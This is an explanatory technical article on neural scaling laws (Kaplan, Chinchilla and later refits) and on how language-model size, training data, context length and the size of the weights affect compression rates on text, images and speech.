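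In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added a constant floor to the power law. This fitted well for transformers trained on images, video, images with captions, and computer-generated maths problems. The loss above the floor fell with compute C as C^(−0.19) for images of 8×8 pixels, C^(−0.10) for 32×32 pixels, C^(−0.14) for video and C^(−0.17) for maths. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor even with data from GPT-3, so they fitted the whole loss and found that it fell as C^(−0.048). They also found that the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data, but the language figure came from Kaplan's own paper, so this agreement is weaker support for Kaplan's rule than it looks.

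### The Chinchilla law

DeepMind's study had larger models and much longer training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss L is in nats per token, and E is the loss floor, which they interpret as the entropy of the text. The term A/N^α is the loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

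To train a model, a computer does about two operations per parameter for each token when it makes the prediction, and about four more when it works out how to adjust the weights. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND. On a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens, and the best split follows from the formula:

1. Replace D by C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
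2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%, and at the best split these two changes cancel.
3. Solve for N and D. The best N is G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and the best D is (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).
4. Put these back into the formula. Both terms turn out to be proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so is their sum, the excess loss.

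With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.70. Halving the excess loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split between model size and data in two ways that don't depend on the formula. First, they picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The best model size grew as C^0.50 by the first method and C^0.49 by the second, against C^0.46 from the formula. All three exponents are well below Kaplan's 0.73. At 10^21 operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that Kaplan's rule gives.

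DeepMind then tested the result at full scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its loss was 0.667 bits per byte on a standard set of web text, compared with 0.691 for Gopher, and 0.337 on program code, compared with 0.377.

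### An error in the Chinchilla fit

The three estimates agreed less well than they seemed to. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs by reading positions and colours off a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these points and got different constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
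|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best N grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Excess loss falls as | C^(−0.155) | C^(−0.178) |

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, so the optimizer stopped before it found the best constants. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The same mistake explains why the paper gave an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the growth of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

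Hoffmann's formula with its original constants implied that the best model at Chinchilla's scale would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, the best model for Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 operations has 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, which is very close to what DeepMind built.

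At that point the size term is 0.080 nats and the data term is 0.076, so the loss is 1.974 nats, of which only 0.157 is excess. Ten times the compute, with the best split between model size and data, would remove 34% of the excess but only 2.7% of the whole loss. Spending all of the extra compute on data, or all of it on a larger model, would still remove 28% of the excess. The split matters more after a hundredfold increase, which would remove 56% of the excess with the best split and 40% with data alone.

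The new constants also suggest that the better split was only part of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. With these constants, the formula predicts a loss gap of 0.026 nats between the two models, or 1.3%, while the measured gap on web text was 3.5%. This comparison is rough, since the formula was fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters and the test text is not the training text. But Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and stored its weights more precisely during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its training set, four times the size of Gopher's, may have overlapped more with the test text.

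In the new fit, the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, because a larger B with a larger β fits the runs almost as well. If the formula is right, the fit determines the floor and the two exponents much more precisely, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's step at each update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, even those that stopped early. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, that this was a small part of the explanation. They rebuilt Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs.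 The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

| Set-up | Best N grows as | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | C^0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | C^0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | C^0.50 | 14 to 16 |

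The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's uncorrected estimate was 0.88. His team lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for the size of the training batches.

The last layer converts the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small share of the compute in a large model, but leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by up to about 90%. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, the best run was about that long or shorter, so they had to train on extra tokens to finish the warmup. As the budget grew, they needed few additional tokens, so nearly all the added compute went into size. Porian and colleagues set the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

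Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the table that gives each vocabulary item its own list of numbers. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings roughly double the parameter count of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only 5% to a model with a billion. Because the embeddings' share shrinks as models grow, the count without them rises proportionally faster than the full count, which makes the exponent too high. When Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula and analysed it in Kaplan's way, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models of at most 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 with the full count and 0.74 without embeddings.

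The counting error explains less of the gap in Porian's experiments, about 0.13 out of 0.34, probably because they used larger models, where the vocabulary takes up a smaller share of the parameters. Both papers end up with an exponent close to 0.5.

The floor is a simpler explanation for the gap between Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05 and Chinchilla's 0.18. Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's describes only the excess above the floor. If the excess falls as C^(−0.178), the whole loss falls with a log-log slope of 0.178 times the excess's share of the loss. That slope is 0.05 when the excess makes up 28% of the loss, which happens at about 2.5 nats with the new constants. By Chinchilla's compute budget, the slope has dropped to 0.014. Kaplan's straight line described small models fairly well, but it fits steadily worse as models grow.

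### Laws in which size and data interact

In the Chinchilla formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predictable Scale* with about 1,000 models, which took some 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and found that the gain from extra data depends on model size. Their law, Farseer, has nine constants and lets both B and β change with model size N. They fitted it to models of up to 6.4 billion parameters and then predicted the loss of larger runs, including a model of 25.1 billion. The average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

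Nine constants may be more than the data need. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, from Meta, add one constant to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. When k is below 1, a larger model gains more from extra data, as happened in the runs. Kaplan's formula also combined size and data inside a single power, but it had no floor on the loss and tied one of its exponents to the outer power.

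The best split of a given budget still minimises the sum inside the brackets, so the excess loss falls as C^(−kαβ/(α+β)). The last column of the table comes from this expression. Li and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, so the floors in the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Training runs | Formula | α | β | k | Floor E | Compute exponent of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
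| StepFun, 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Meta, 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.10 |

On both sets of runs, the new formula has a much lower floor and a smaller exponent. Videau and colleagues warn against taking a floor near zero literally. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between the floor and a slowly shrinking excess. The estimate that ten times the compute removes 30% of the excess therefore depends on the formula. With the Skaling constants, ten times the compute removes 15% or 21% of a larger excess.

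The evidence that the new formula predicts better is good but uneven. The new formula cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's three largest runs, which were far outside the fitted range, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on StepFun's. On DeepMind's original Chinchilla measurements, k was close to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well. For developers who always train at one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a plain power law in compute plus a constant works nearly as well. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, its error on the runs that used the most compute was 0.77%, against 0.88% for Skaling and 3.47% for the Chinchilla formula.

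Papers differ on how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. Li and colleagues conclude that it rises steadily, and that Chinchilla's 20 is right only at around 10^20 to 10^21 operations. Videau and colleagues analysed StepFun's runs and found that the ratio falls with compute C, roughly as C^(−0.11) by their formula and as C^(−0.14) or C^(−0.15) when they estimate it from the measured losses without a formula. On Meta's runs, their formula gives a rising ratio. The safest conclusion is that 20 is reasonable for mid-sized budgets, and that whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute depends on the data and the network.

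### Repeated text, better text and other changes

All of these laws assume that the model trains only on fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers what happens when fresh text runs out. It counts each derived token, meaning one that comes from reusing existing data, as a fraction of a fresh token. That fraction shrinks as a power law in the model's size, the amount of fresh data and the amount of derived data. As an invented example, suppose a developer trains on 100 billion fresh tokens four times, and each repeated token is worth half a fresh one. The model then learns as if from 250 billion fresh tokens, but training takes the compute needed for 400 billion. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the data term of the loss is 0.197 nats after one pass and 0.141 after four, compared with 0.119 for 400 billion fresh tokens.

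Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower with higher-quality data. The choice of dataset made less difference in DeepMind's tests, where the best model size grew as C^0.50 on filtered web text and C^0.53 on program code.

The exponents depend on the data as well as the network, and outside language they can be very different. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to 22 models trained on measurements of individual cells and gets α = 0.81 and β = 0.57. The excess loss falls as C^(−0.33), so ten times the compute removes 54% of it, nearly twice as much as for text. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that pretraining on a chosen mixture of data shifted the best split of compute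 between model size and data from balanced to strongly favouring data.

Better optimization can change the measured exponent even if it hardly helps large models. In Porian's experiments, a shorter warmup and separate tuning for each model size lowered the loss substantially at small compute budgets but only slightly at large ones, which flattened the curve. Lowering the learning rate during each run helped at every scale, much as Adam did in Baidu's tests.

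For mixture-of-experts models, N in the formula C = 6ND should count only the parameters that each token uses, because these models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that adding experts helps less as the model gets larger. Hoffmann and colleagues think that study may have understated the benefit because, like Kaplan's, it trained every model on the same number of tokens.

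The split between model size and training data that minimizes training compute does not always minimize total compute, because running the finished model also takes compute for every token. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work by Sardana and colleagues showing that when many people will use a model, it can be better to train a smaller one for longer. It also cites Gadre and colleagues, who found that scaling laws still predict the loss of models trained well past the compute-optimal point. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model half the size of the compute-optimal one reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training it takes about a quarter more compute, but running it takes half as much per token.

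## Do language models follow the same law when they are used as compressors?

In one sense they must, because a model's log loss determines the size of the compressed file. But each scaling study measured a family of models that one team had trained for the purpose, usually on text much like the test text. Later tests measured how well the law holds for published models from many laboratories, for text written after training, and for data other than text.

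### Eighty models on newly published text

Tan and colleagues ran the largest direct test. They collected 7,000 texts for July 2026, 500 in each of 14 categories that include English fiction, news, physics papers and Python code. They cut each text to at most 3,584 tokens under eight different tokenizers, so that every model received the same bytes. They then measured the compression rate (CR) of 80 open models with 135 million to 36 billion parameters. With P as the number of parameters in billions, the best fit was

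CR = 3.200·P^(−0.290) + 5.328

The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models (R² = 0.915), and its typical error is 0.29 percentage points. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten roughly halves the part of the rate above the floor of 5.328%, since 10^(−0.290) is 0.51.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, 30^(−0.290) is 0.373. Multiplying by 3.200 gives 1.19, and adding the floor gives 6.5%. The same steps give 5.8% for a trillion parameters, so a model 33 times larger would make the compressed file about 12% smaller. The 5.8% is an extrapolation, because the largest model tested has 36 billion parameters.

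Tan and colleagues also fitted a curve to only the twenty models that no other model of equal or smaller size beats. The curve is CR = 3.244·P^(−0.304) + 5.016.

| Parameters | All 80 models | Best 20 models | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8.53% | 8.26% | 0.27 |
| 30 billion | 6.52% | 6.17% | 0.35 |
| 1 trillion | 5.76% | 5.41% | 0.35 |

At a trillion parameters, the two fits differ by nearly half of the 0.76-point improvement that the main fit predicts for growing from 30 billion to a trillion. The curve for the best models reaches 5.76% at about 127 billion parameters, an eighth of the size at which the main fit does. The gap is just as wide at 30 billion, so it comes mostly from differences in how well laboratories train their models. The second fit's R² of 0.992 is less impressive than it looks, because the selection excludes every model that lags behind.

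Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) independently found similar results in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They scored 77 public models on web text from August 2026 and fitted a separate exponent to each model family, with one floor for all of them. The exponents range from 0.191 for Pythia to 0.313 for Delphi, with Qwen at 0.22 to 0.25. The shared floor is 0.317 nats per byte, a compression rate of 5.7%, and they consider anything from 4.7% to 6.0% plausible. Both of Tan's floors fall inside that range, although the texts were different.

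### Code scales faster than fiction

Tan and colleagues repeated both fits for each type of text.

| Text type | Exponent, all models | Floor, all models | Exponent, best models | Floor, best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.317 | 4.040 | −0.372 | 3.831 |
| Scientific papers | −0.309 | 5.543 | −0.349 | 5.410 |
| Encyclopedia articles | −0.293 | 5.755 | −0.575 | 6.661 |
| News | −0.214 | 6.124 | −0.313 | 6.636 |
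| English fiction | −0.146 | 5.996 | −0.244 | 7.475 |

In the main fits, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters shrinks compressed code by 23% and compressed fiction by 14%. The order of the exponents is plausible, but the individual values are uncertain. For fiction, the fit to the best models has a floor 1.5 points higher than the fit to all models, which should not happen if the floor is a property of the text. But both fiction curves predict a rate of about 8.1% at a trillion parameters. As with the fits to training runs, the predicted rates are more trustworthy than the exponent or the floor alone.

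The fit is worst for encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, where R² is 0.594. Marin 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size and compress English encyclopedia articles almost equally well (7.86% and 7.66%). Marin compresses the non-English articles less well than Llama (10.45% against 7.45%), because size can't make up for having little training data in a language.

### Why parameters are a poor stand-in for training compute

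Comparisons across laboratories tend to use parameter counts, because these are public for every open model while training compute often isn't. But training compute also grows with the number of training tokens, which varies widely between laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models have the same architecture, but Qwen2 trained on about 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, so each Qwen2.5 model used about 2.6 times the compute of its Qwen2 counterpart. *Information Capacity* reports that this lowered the loss by 0.4% to 1.0% on a mixture of texts and by 1.8% to 3.3% on English PDF documents. A plot against parameters would put both models at the same horizontal position and hide the difference in compute.

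The choice of data matters too. *Information Capacity* also tracks TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from 0.5 trillion to 3 trillion training tokens. The loss fell by 17%, but nearly all of the drop came between 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens and between 2 and 2.5 trillion, probably because some parts of the training data were better than others.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison further because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters and activates 2.7 billion per token. Its loss is slightly lower than that of the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 (2.895 bits per token against 2.944), and it needs 18% as many operations to run. Tan's fits count the parameters of all the experts, so the two models would count as nearly the same size.

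Newer models also do better at a given size. In Tan's results, Qwen3.5 with 4.2 billion parameters has an average rate of 6.98% over the 14 categories, ahead of Meta's much older Llama 2 with 13 billion, at 7.23%. Part of that lead may come from newer training data, which covers more of the people and events in the 2026 test texts. Tan and colleagues also say they can't rule out that some models were trained on copies of the test texts.

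This makes it hard to convert the exponent of 0.29 into an exponent for compute. If a laboratory trains models of every size on the same number of tokens, compute grows in proportion to parameters and the exponent stays at 0.29. If it raises tokens in proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, compute grows as the square of the parameters and the exponent is half as large, about 0.145. That is close to the 0.155 of the original Chinchilla fit, but the 80 models come from many laboratories, and their mixture lies somewhere between these two cases.

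### One family on one dataset

An informal 2025 experiment, which one person described in a short online post, avoids most of these problems. It used Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same dataset, the Pile, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The author fed each model the first 4.2 MB of enwik8 in pieces of 2,048 bytes and computed the compressed size.

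| Parameters | 1,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 32,000 steps | 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 22.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| 160 million | 21.8% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| 410 million | 22.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| 1 billion | 20.7% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 20.7% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 11.5% |

Compression improved with both model size and training, and each increased the benefit of the other. After 1,000 steps, a model with 20 times the parameters produced a compressed file only 7% smaller than the smaller model's. By the end of training, its file was 34% smaller. The newer scaling formulas add this interaction to the Chinchilla law.

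The two smallest models got slightly worse late in training. The 70-million-parameter model went from 17.0% to 17.5%, and both models got about two points worse on images. This is possibly because a model with no spare capacity loses some accuracy on this kind of text as it fits the rest of its training data better.

The author fitted a power law without a floor, but the text results flatten as the models get larger. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the final results is −0.18 between 70 million and 410 million parameters and −0.09 between 410 million and 1.4 billion, as one would expect if the curve were approaching a floor. The test used only five models and about four megabytes of text, and the Pile contains English Wikipedia, so some of the test articles were probably in the models' training data. The results support the general shape of the law but are too limited to determine an exponent.

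### Images and sound

Language models are trained on almost no images or audio, so the scaling laws give no reason to expect them to compress either well. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They cut small greyscale patches out of photographs and wrote out the pixels row by row, one byte each, then did the same with samples of recorded speech. The models accept only 128 plain text characters, but a byte has 256 possible values, so the researchers dropped the last bit of every byte, gave the models the rest as text, and stored the dropped bits uncompressed. *LUMI* (2026) points out that some interface of this kind is unavoidable, because a language model takes in and predicts text tokens, while an image coder needs probabilities for pixel values.

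| Compressor | Wikipedia (enwik9) | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, whole file at once | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG (images) or FLAC (audio), better of two settings | – | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The largest model beat PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. These rates leave out the size of the model, and including it would reverse the result on a one-gigabyte file. The paper's abstract gives rates for the largest model that are 4.6 points lower in both cases, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. The equal gap looks more like a change in how the team counted some fixed overhead than like two different experiments. The model beats PNG and FLAC under both sets of rates.

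The benefit from size is larger than the table suggests, because the uncompressed bits take up 12.5% of the original file whatever the model predicts. Excluding those bits, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 29% fewer bits than the 1-billion-parameter model on images and 31% fewer on speech, compared with 27% fewer on Wikipedia. So extra parameters helped about as much on data that the models had never trained on as on ordinary text. A frozen model can compress unfamiliar data only by picking up the patterns of the image or recording as it reads, and larger models seem to do this better.

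The Pythia experiment showed the same trend on a smaller scale. As the models grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the rate for images fell from 51.3% to 43.6% and the rate for speech from 46.6% to 38.5%. The rates themselves aren't comparable with DeepMind's, however. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model appears to compress images better than the largest Chinchilla but speech worse than the smallest, so the data must have been prepared or counted differently in the two experiments.

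Small models don't transfer this way. Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia alone, and it more than doubled the size of the image and speech files because it gave high probability to the wrong byte nearly every time. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 GB of raw bytes from text, images, audio or mixtures of these. The models compressed well whenever their training data had included the same kind of file, and failed to beat standard compressors when it had not. Mixing in other kinds of data didn't help either. Models trained on 33 GB of text compressed text better than models trained on 82.5 GB of text and another 82.5 GB of images or audio.

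### Longer context as a way to spend compute

A developer can also use more compute by giving a model a longer context. Tan and colleagues tested this on longer versions of the scientific papers, up to 32 kibibytes. They compared an attention-based model, a recurrent model and a hybrid of the two, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attention-based model uses all the earlier tokens to process each new one. The recurrent model summarizes the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, so the compute per token stays the same however long the document is. The table shows how the compression rate changes with position in the document.

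| Model | Design | Change per doubling of position, points | Gap to Qwen3 at 1–2 KiB | Gap to Qwen3 at 16–32 KiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | attention | −0.426 | – | – |
| Falcon-H1-7B | hybrid | −0.454 | +0.025 | −0.082 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | recurrent | −0.314 | −0.067 | +0.367 |

The recurrent model starts slightly ahead and falls behind as the document goes on, presumably because its memory can't hold everything that would be useful later. Training on longer documents reduces the problem. RWKV models trained on contexts of 16,384 tokens fell less far behind Qwen3 than older versions trained on 4,096.

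For short documents, extra context adds very little compute. By the figures in *Information Capacity*, doubling the text length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raises Qwen3-8B's operations per token by 2%, from 15.4 billion to 15.7 billion, and lowers its loss by 1.8%. Moving from the 4-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 lowers the loss by 5.2% but doubles the operations. The advantage of context shrinks as texts get longer, because the operations attention needs per token grow in proportion to the length of the text. At around 50,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as the rest of Qwen3-8B, and beyond that point each doubling of the context comes closer to doubling the total operations per token.

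The gains also shrink. At a constant 0.43 points per doubling, a rate of 7% would reach zero after about 16 more doublings, which is impossible for text with any unpredictability. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured four models on books and scientific PDFs over twelve doublings of context. The code length kept falling with no plateau, but the gain from each doubling shrank as a power law.

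Training with more context isn't always better. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books and changed only the length of the training window. Loss on standard test passages improved up to a window of about 8,192 tokens and then got worse, even though longer windows used more compute. Their explanation is that a model that can look up a fact earlier in the text gains less from storing it in its weights, so it lacks the fact when the test passage is short. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues had to divide limited training compute between model size and context, and the best division depended on the data. For text, larger models with a context of at most 2,048 bytes did best, while for images a smaller model with a context of 8,192 bytes did better.

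At the far end of this scale, a model learns everything it knows about a language from its context. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a network only on synthetic data, then tested it on Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as guessing at random, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes. Like the online compressors in the contests, the network learned as it processed the text, but it did so without changing its weights.

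### Compression per unit of inference compute

*Information Capacity* puts the saving in bits and the cost of running a model into one score:

score = (original bits per token − compressed bits per token + b) / log2(operations per token)

The constant b is an offset that the paper sets separately for each test dataset. For Qwen3-8B on mixed text, a token stands for 33.80 bits of original text and takes 2.868 bits after compression, and b is −24. The numerator is therefore 33.80 − 2.868 − 24 = 6.93. Dividing it by 33.8, the base-2 logarithm of the 15.4 billion operations the model performs per token, gives a score of 0.205. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 0.207 with only 7% as many operations per token.

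The two scores are so close because the paper chose the offset b to cancel the steady fall in score that otherwise occurs as models in a series grow. A constant score means that each doubling of inference compute saves the same number of bits per token, about 0.2 for Qwen3. This is a logarithmic law rather than a power law with a floor. It fits the small Qwen3 models well and the large ones less well. Each doubling of operations saves 0.20 bits per token between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only 0.13 between 8 and 14 billion. If extrapolated, the formula would also bring the loss to zero at about 16,000 times the compute of Qwen3-8B.

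The formula still predicts well over the range of existing models. It predicted the loss of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to within 0.5% on one dataset, using only the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Across the Qwen2.5 series, its errors ranged from −6% to +8%, while Kaplan's power law was sometimes off by more than 25%. The comparison favored the formula, because its offset had been chosen to suit series like these, while Kaplan's exponent dates from 2020 and the power law doesn't include a minimum loss.

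A more serious problem with using the score to rank models from different laboratories is that it depends mainly on the tokenizer. The correlation between a model's score and the average amount of text in its tokens is above 0.98. The paper treats this as an advantage, because longer tokens mean fewer steps for the same text. But subtracting 24 bits from the numerator exaggerates small differences in token length. GLM-4-9B scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B on mixed text (0.229 against 0.178), but Llama compresses the text slightly better (to 8.6% of its original size, against 8.7%) and uses about 9% fewer operations per byte.

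## What changes when the model's own size counts?

The compression rates of language models in the last section leave out the weights. Anyone who wants to decompress the file needs those too, and at two bytes per parameter a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. Adding them gives the two-part description length:

total bits = L(M) + log2(1/P(X|M))

The total description length is L(M), the number of bits it takes to store the model M, plus the ideal code length of the data X under that model. In statistics, the minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

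In the Hutter Prize's Q&A page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter explains why the score must count both the model's bits and the data's bits. A model that gives enwik9 a probability of 1 needs no bits for the data, but it has to contain the whole file. A model that treats all files as equally likely is tiny, but it doesn't compress the data. The model's bits must also count in full. If only half of them counted, an entrant could halve the compressed file's contribution to the score by moving it into the model.

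### The best model size depends on the amount of text

Adding parameters shrinks the compressed text by less and less, while every parameter takes the same space to store. The total therefore falls at first and then rises. The curve that *Uncheatable Eval* fitted to 80 open models gives a rough idea of where it turns. For S gigabytes of text and a model with P billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the total in gigabytes is

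S × (0.05328 + 0.032·P^(−0.290)) + 2P

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives 2P = 0.290 × 0.032·S·P^(−0.290). Here 2P is the size of the weights and 0.032·S·P^(−0.290) is the part of the compressed text above the loss floor, so at the best size the weights take up 29% as much space as that part. The best P grows as S^(1/1.29), so with ten times as much text, the best model is about six times larger.

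| Text | Best model | Weights | Compressed text | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 0.55 billion parameters | 1.1 GB | 9.1 GB | 10.2% |
| 1 TB | 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB | 75.9 GB | 8.3% |
| 10 TB | 20 billion | 39 GB | 668 GB | 7.1% |

A model with 30 billion parameters would compress the terabyte to 65 GB, but its weights would add another 60 GB.

Delétang and colleagues tested this with small transformers they trained on enwik8. They counted two bytes per parameter toward the total rate, which they measured on the first 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of the Wikipedia file. For every file, the total rate rose again once the model passed a certain size, and that size was larger for larger files. The table below shows the effect for three of their models. It adds the size of the weights to each model's rate on enwik9, so the totals for the two shorter files are approximate.

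| Parameters | Weights | Rate without weights | Total, 10 MB | Total, 100 MB | Total, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.4 MB | 30.9% | 34.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 800,000 | 1.6 MB | 21.7% | 37.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| 3.2 million | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 81.0% | 23.4% | 17.7% |

The smallest model is best for 10 MB of data, the two larger ones tie at 100 MB, and the largest is best for 1 GB. The best size for 1 GB is probably larger still. In a separate test of tokenizers, Delétang and colleagues got compression rates of 13.6% with 6.4 million parameters and 6.4% with 38 million. Including the weights raises these to 14.9% and 14.0%, which removes nearly all of the gain. The 6.4% is hard to believe because it is lower than the 8.3% that Chinchilla got with 70 billion parameters, but a higher rate would only make the larger model look less worthwhile.

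For pretrained models, the weights make up almost all of the total compressed size. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the total for enwik9 is 1,409% of the file's original size, and with the largest Chinchilla it is 14,008%. Ordinary compressors shrink the weights only slightly. Gzip reduced those of the 38-million-parameter transformer to 92.2% of their original size, and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

### The break-even sum

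A larger model pays for itself once the bits it saves on the text equal the bits its extra weights take up. The essayist Gwern works an example in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, with a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte:

- 1 TB is 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits.
- 8 × 10^12 bits / 0.01 bits per byte = 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 800 TB of text.

That is 800,000 times the length of enwik9. The larger model could never win on enwik9, because the Hutter Prize record is 110.8 MB in total and any model bigger than that would lose even if it predicted every byte perfectly.

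The same calculation for the Chinchilla models gives less extreme results. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters adds 12 GB of weights and lowers the compression rate on Wikipedia from 11.3% to 10.2%, so the larger model saves space overall once there is more than about 1.1 TB of similar text to compress. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion adds 126 GB and lowers the rate to 8.3%, which saves space overall beyond about 6.6 TB. Both amounts of text are small compared with what language models are now trained on, but far larger than any compression contest has used.

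### How online compression avoids the charge

An online compressor sends no weights, because the receiver repeats the training on the text it has decoded. The model still adds to the compressed size, because text early in the file gets longer codes.

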